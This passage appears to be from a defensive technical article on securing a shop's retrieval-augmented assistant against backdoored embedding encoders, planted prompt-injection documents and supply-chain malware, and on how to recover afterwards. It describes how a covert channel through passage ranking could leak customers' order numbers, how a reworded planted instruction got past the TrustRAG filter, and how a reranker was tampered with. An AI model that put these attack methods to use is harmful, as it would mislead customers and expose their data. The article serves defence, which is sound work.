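| LiteLLM | Model provider | Provider key with a spending limit | Read prompts, change answers and use up the budget |

Isolation works best for the encoder because its job is narrow. LangChain and LiteLLM have to handle customers' messages, so the developer can't keep all valuable data from them. The network limits would still have stopped the March version of the LiteLLM malware from sending data to its look-alike address. But they might not stop a thief who sends the data to an account the thief holds with the permitted model provider.

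Build servers need the same separation, since many of the secrets stolen through LiteLLM came from them. The job that installs and tests packages shouldn't hold the key that publishes the shop's software.

#### What a malicious loader could still reach

Code inside the isolated encoder can still read every customer's question, and it could leak a little of this information through the search itself. An attacker could visit the shop's website and ask a prearranged question, and the code would return a vector that makes the assistant cite one particular passage out of 2,000. The choice of passage conveys slightly more than a three-digit number, so three such questions would be enough to reveal another customer's eight-digit order number. This would take far more work than stealing a key, but the network block would not prevent it.

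A container also shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on, and a flaw there could let the code escape. A virtual machine gives stronger separation. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that the July intrusion at Hugging Face was caught by detecting unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure. The shop can monitor its encoder quite easily, because any attempt to make an outgoing connection is suspicious.

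None of these measures affects a backdoored encoder that contains no malicious code. It reads no forbidden files and makes no network connections. It still turns a question into 384 numbers, but those numbers cause the system to retrieve the wrong page.

### Controls on the search results

The developer can still reduce the effect of a wrong ranking after the encoder has produced it. Most studies of these controls use an honest encoder and planted documents, so their results may not carry over:

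| Control | Tested against a backdoored encoder? |
|---|---|
| Detecting instructions in retrieved text | No |
| Filtering suspicious groups of passages | Yes, but it failed once the attacker adapted |
| Combining the encoder with keyword search | Yes, in one set-up, where it failed |
| Adding a second encoder | No |
| Re-sorting results with another model | No |
| Showing sources to the user | No |
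| Capping the number of searches | Yes, and answers still got worse |

#### Treating retrieved text as untrusted

The assistant should treat a retrieved passage as evidence, never as an order. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on a product search much like the shop's. Each attack added text to one product's description to make a language model recommend that product. When the product started in tenth place, the added text pushed it out of the retriever's top ten in about a fifth of cases, because the description then matched the question less well.

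No ready-made detector worked against all the attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of the attacks, and it scored 97.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. That is encouraging for known attacks, but an attacker could write something unlike the examples. A backdoored encoder could also remove the retriever's accidental protection by ranking the altered description first.

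A detector of this kind looks for instructions, and neither the Pavia Cathedral article nor an outdated returns page contains any. Requiring a person to approve actions such as refunds works whether or not a detector spots the bad passage.

Other defences compare the retrieved passages with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups them by meaning and removes suspicious groups, but acknowledges that the signal may be too weak when only a few passages are poisoned, and the cathedral attack needs only one. Dai and colleagues tested a similar filter, TrustRAG, against their edited encoder. TrustRAG reduced the share of false answers to 21.83%, but the share rose to 71.67% after they reworded the planted instruction.

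*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks when a document enters the corpus, when the retriever finds it, and when the generator answers. These checks cut the success rate of planted documents from 79% to 1%, but the attacker didn't try to evade them. The last check used models from three vendors, and agreement among them was associated more with wrong answers than with right ones, so the shop shouldn't take agreement among several models as proof that an answer is right.

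#### Adding keyword search or a second encoder

Keyword search, which has no weights to tamper with, can also run alongside the encoder. This hybrid search gives each document the score

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

where v is the encoder's score, b the keyword score, both scaled from 0 to 1, and α the encoder's share of the total.

Thornton (2026) tested this in *Semantic Chameleon* with attacks that each planted two documents in a collection from a security question-and-answer site. The encoder alone returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks. Hybrid search never returned both at α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, however, hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 trials.

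An attacker who wrote the documents to match both kinds of search also got them returned in every trial. Thornton reports success rates of 20 to 44% for this attack, counting only documents that mostly stayed out of ordinary results. Thornton presents these rates as an improvement on the original 38%, but on the same stricter measure the original attack, which targeted the encoder alone, succeeded in 6% of cases. The adaptive test used a much smaller sample of documents, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they aren't evidence that hybrid search can withstand a prepared attacker.

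Hybrid search, which combines encoder and keyword scores, did little to limit a tampered encoder. Dai and colleagues weighted the encoder score at 0.7 (α) and the keyword score at 0.3, and the search still returned their planted instruction for every target question. The generator gave the false answer in 90% of cases. If the planted text scores 1 from the encoder and 0 from keyword search, its total is 0.7, so a genuine page with a perfect keyword score needs more than 0.57 from the encoder to beat it. The generator also received five passages, so the instruction didn't have to rank first.

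With α at 0.3, the planted text would score only 0.3, and any page with a keyword score above 0.43 would rank above it whatever the encoder did. Dai and colleagues didn't test this setting. It would make the shop's search worse at finding pages that don't use the customer's words, and an attacker could still raise the planted text's score by adding keywords to it.

The cathedral attack might be easier to counter, because its attacker can't edit the article to add keywords. The developer could reserve three places for the encoder's results and three for keyword results. The right page would then have a good chance of reaching the generator, although the wrong page would reach it too. A second encoder from an unrelated publisher could fill the three keyword places instead, and an attacker would then have to compromise both encoders. The second encoder would need its own index. Neither arrangement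 has a published test against a backdoored encoder.

#### Re-sorting the results

A reranker reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) combined defences of this kind with others at the generation stage, and tested them with one planted document per question and an encoder that had not been tampered with. The share of false answers fell from 57.5% to 25.6%, but each answer took about six times as long.

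A reranker is usually another downloaded model, and an attacker can tamper with it in the same way. In a small test, Dai and colleagues edited one so that its average score for a planted instruction rose from 0.000 to 0.999 across 50 questions. Its scores for other passages changed by less than 0.005 on average. They didn't test a complete attack through a reranker, or how well an unmodified reranker protects against a compromised encoder.

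#### Showing sources and capping searches

If the assistant shows the source page for each answer, a customer who asks about a racing driver and sees an article about a cathedral will know that something is wrong. Sources help less when the wrong page looks plausible. For example, a link to the shop's own outdated returns page could make a false deadline more convincing, unless the page shows its date. The studies described here don't measure how often users would notice these errors.

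Capping the number of search rounds limits resource use more effectively than it protects answers. When Xu and colleagues tested the attack that prolongs searching, they allowed up to 100 rounds, and the longest triggered search took 33. A cap of five would have stopped that search early, but the average was only about four rounds even at the attack's highest setting, and some normal searches also exceeded five. Answers still suffered when caps were in place. The large losses on questions that naturally contained "author" occurred with a limit of three rounds, and in other examples the agent reached a limit of five and returned no answer.

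### Recovering after discovery

When the developer learns that her encoder is malicious, she can switch the assistant to keyword search while she investigates. She then has to find every copy of the encoder and every version fine-tuned from it. She should keep one isolated copy as evidence.

If the component may have run code, she should rebuild the affected machines before replacing their credentials, because malware still running could steal the new ones. She also has to cancel the old keys at the service that issued them, which LiteLLM failed to do with its leaked master key.

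A clean encoder won't remove documents an attacker has planted, so the shop has to check the corpus as well. Logs of each question, the passages returned and the encoder's revision would help it find customers who received wrong answers. Morin advises backing up model weights as carefully as databases, which would give the shop a known earlier version to restore.

#### Why the whole corpus needs new vectors

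The developer can't keep the old index, even if the new encoder also produces 384 numbers, because each encoder arranges texts in its own way. In the earlier two-number example, the question was at (0.6, 0.8) and the right page at (0.8, 0.6), which gave a score of 0.96. Suppose the new encoder rotates everything by a quarter turn. The question moves to (−0.8, 0.6) and the page to (−0.6, 0.8), and their score is still 0.96. But if she compares the new question with the old page, the score is −0.28. She has to build a new index, as Xu and colleagues did for every encoder they repaired.

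For a hosted encoder that charges by the token, the cost of encoding everything again is

cost = passages × tokens per passage × price per token

One million passages of 200 tokens each contain 200 million tokens. Encoding them would cost $4 at an assumed price of $0.02 per million tokens, or $40 at $0.20. If the company runs the encoder on a rented graphics card at $2 an hour and processes 500 passages a second, the job takes about 33 minutes and costs $1.11. These rates are illustrative, but even at ten times these prices the bill would be at most $400. The shop's 2,000 passages would cost less than a cent at the lowest rate.

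The staff time would probably cost much more, because somebody has to choose a new encoder, test it, and adjust any score limits set for the old one. The new vectors for a million passages take up only about 1.5 gigabytes if each number uses four bytes, so a company can build the new index beside the old one and switch once it works. The company must have kept the original texts, because it can't reliably recover them from the vectors.

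### Using a hosted encoder instead

The shop could also pay a provider to turn its texts into vectors. It would then have no model files to load, which removes the danger from pickle files and custom code in the encoder's repository. It would still need software to contact the provider, and the malicious release of Mistral's library in May 2026 showed that such software can carry malware too.

The provider would receive every passage in the index and every customer's question. This hardly matters for public help pages, but customers may type names, addresses or order numbers into their questions, and a company's internal memos may be too sensitive to send. The shop would also have another key to protect, and its search would stop whenever the provider had an outage.

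The developer couldn't record the hash of a hosted encoder or scan its weights, so she would have to rely on the provider's checks, though a reputable provider is less likely than an unknown account on a hub to supply a backdoored model. If the provider withdrew the model, she would have to encode the corpus again on the provider's schedule.

A hosted encoder doesn't keep out planted documents either. Qian tested documents made for one encoder on others, including commercial ones, and on average they reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions. An attacker who knows the exact encoder may do better. Thornton tested documents tailored to a security company's collection and its encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the shop also uses. These documents ranked first or second in all three scenarios, while documents made for another collection and encoder never appeared. The test covered only three scenarios,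 and both the collection and the encoder differed, so it's unclear how much the encoder mattered.

An isolated all-MiniLM-L6-v2 seems the better choice for the shop. It is small, comes as safetensors and needs no custom code, and customers' questions stay on the shop's server until the assistant sends them to the generator. A hosted encoder makes more sense for a team that would otherwise run an unfamiliar model with custom code and has nobody to maintain its container.
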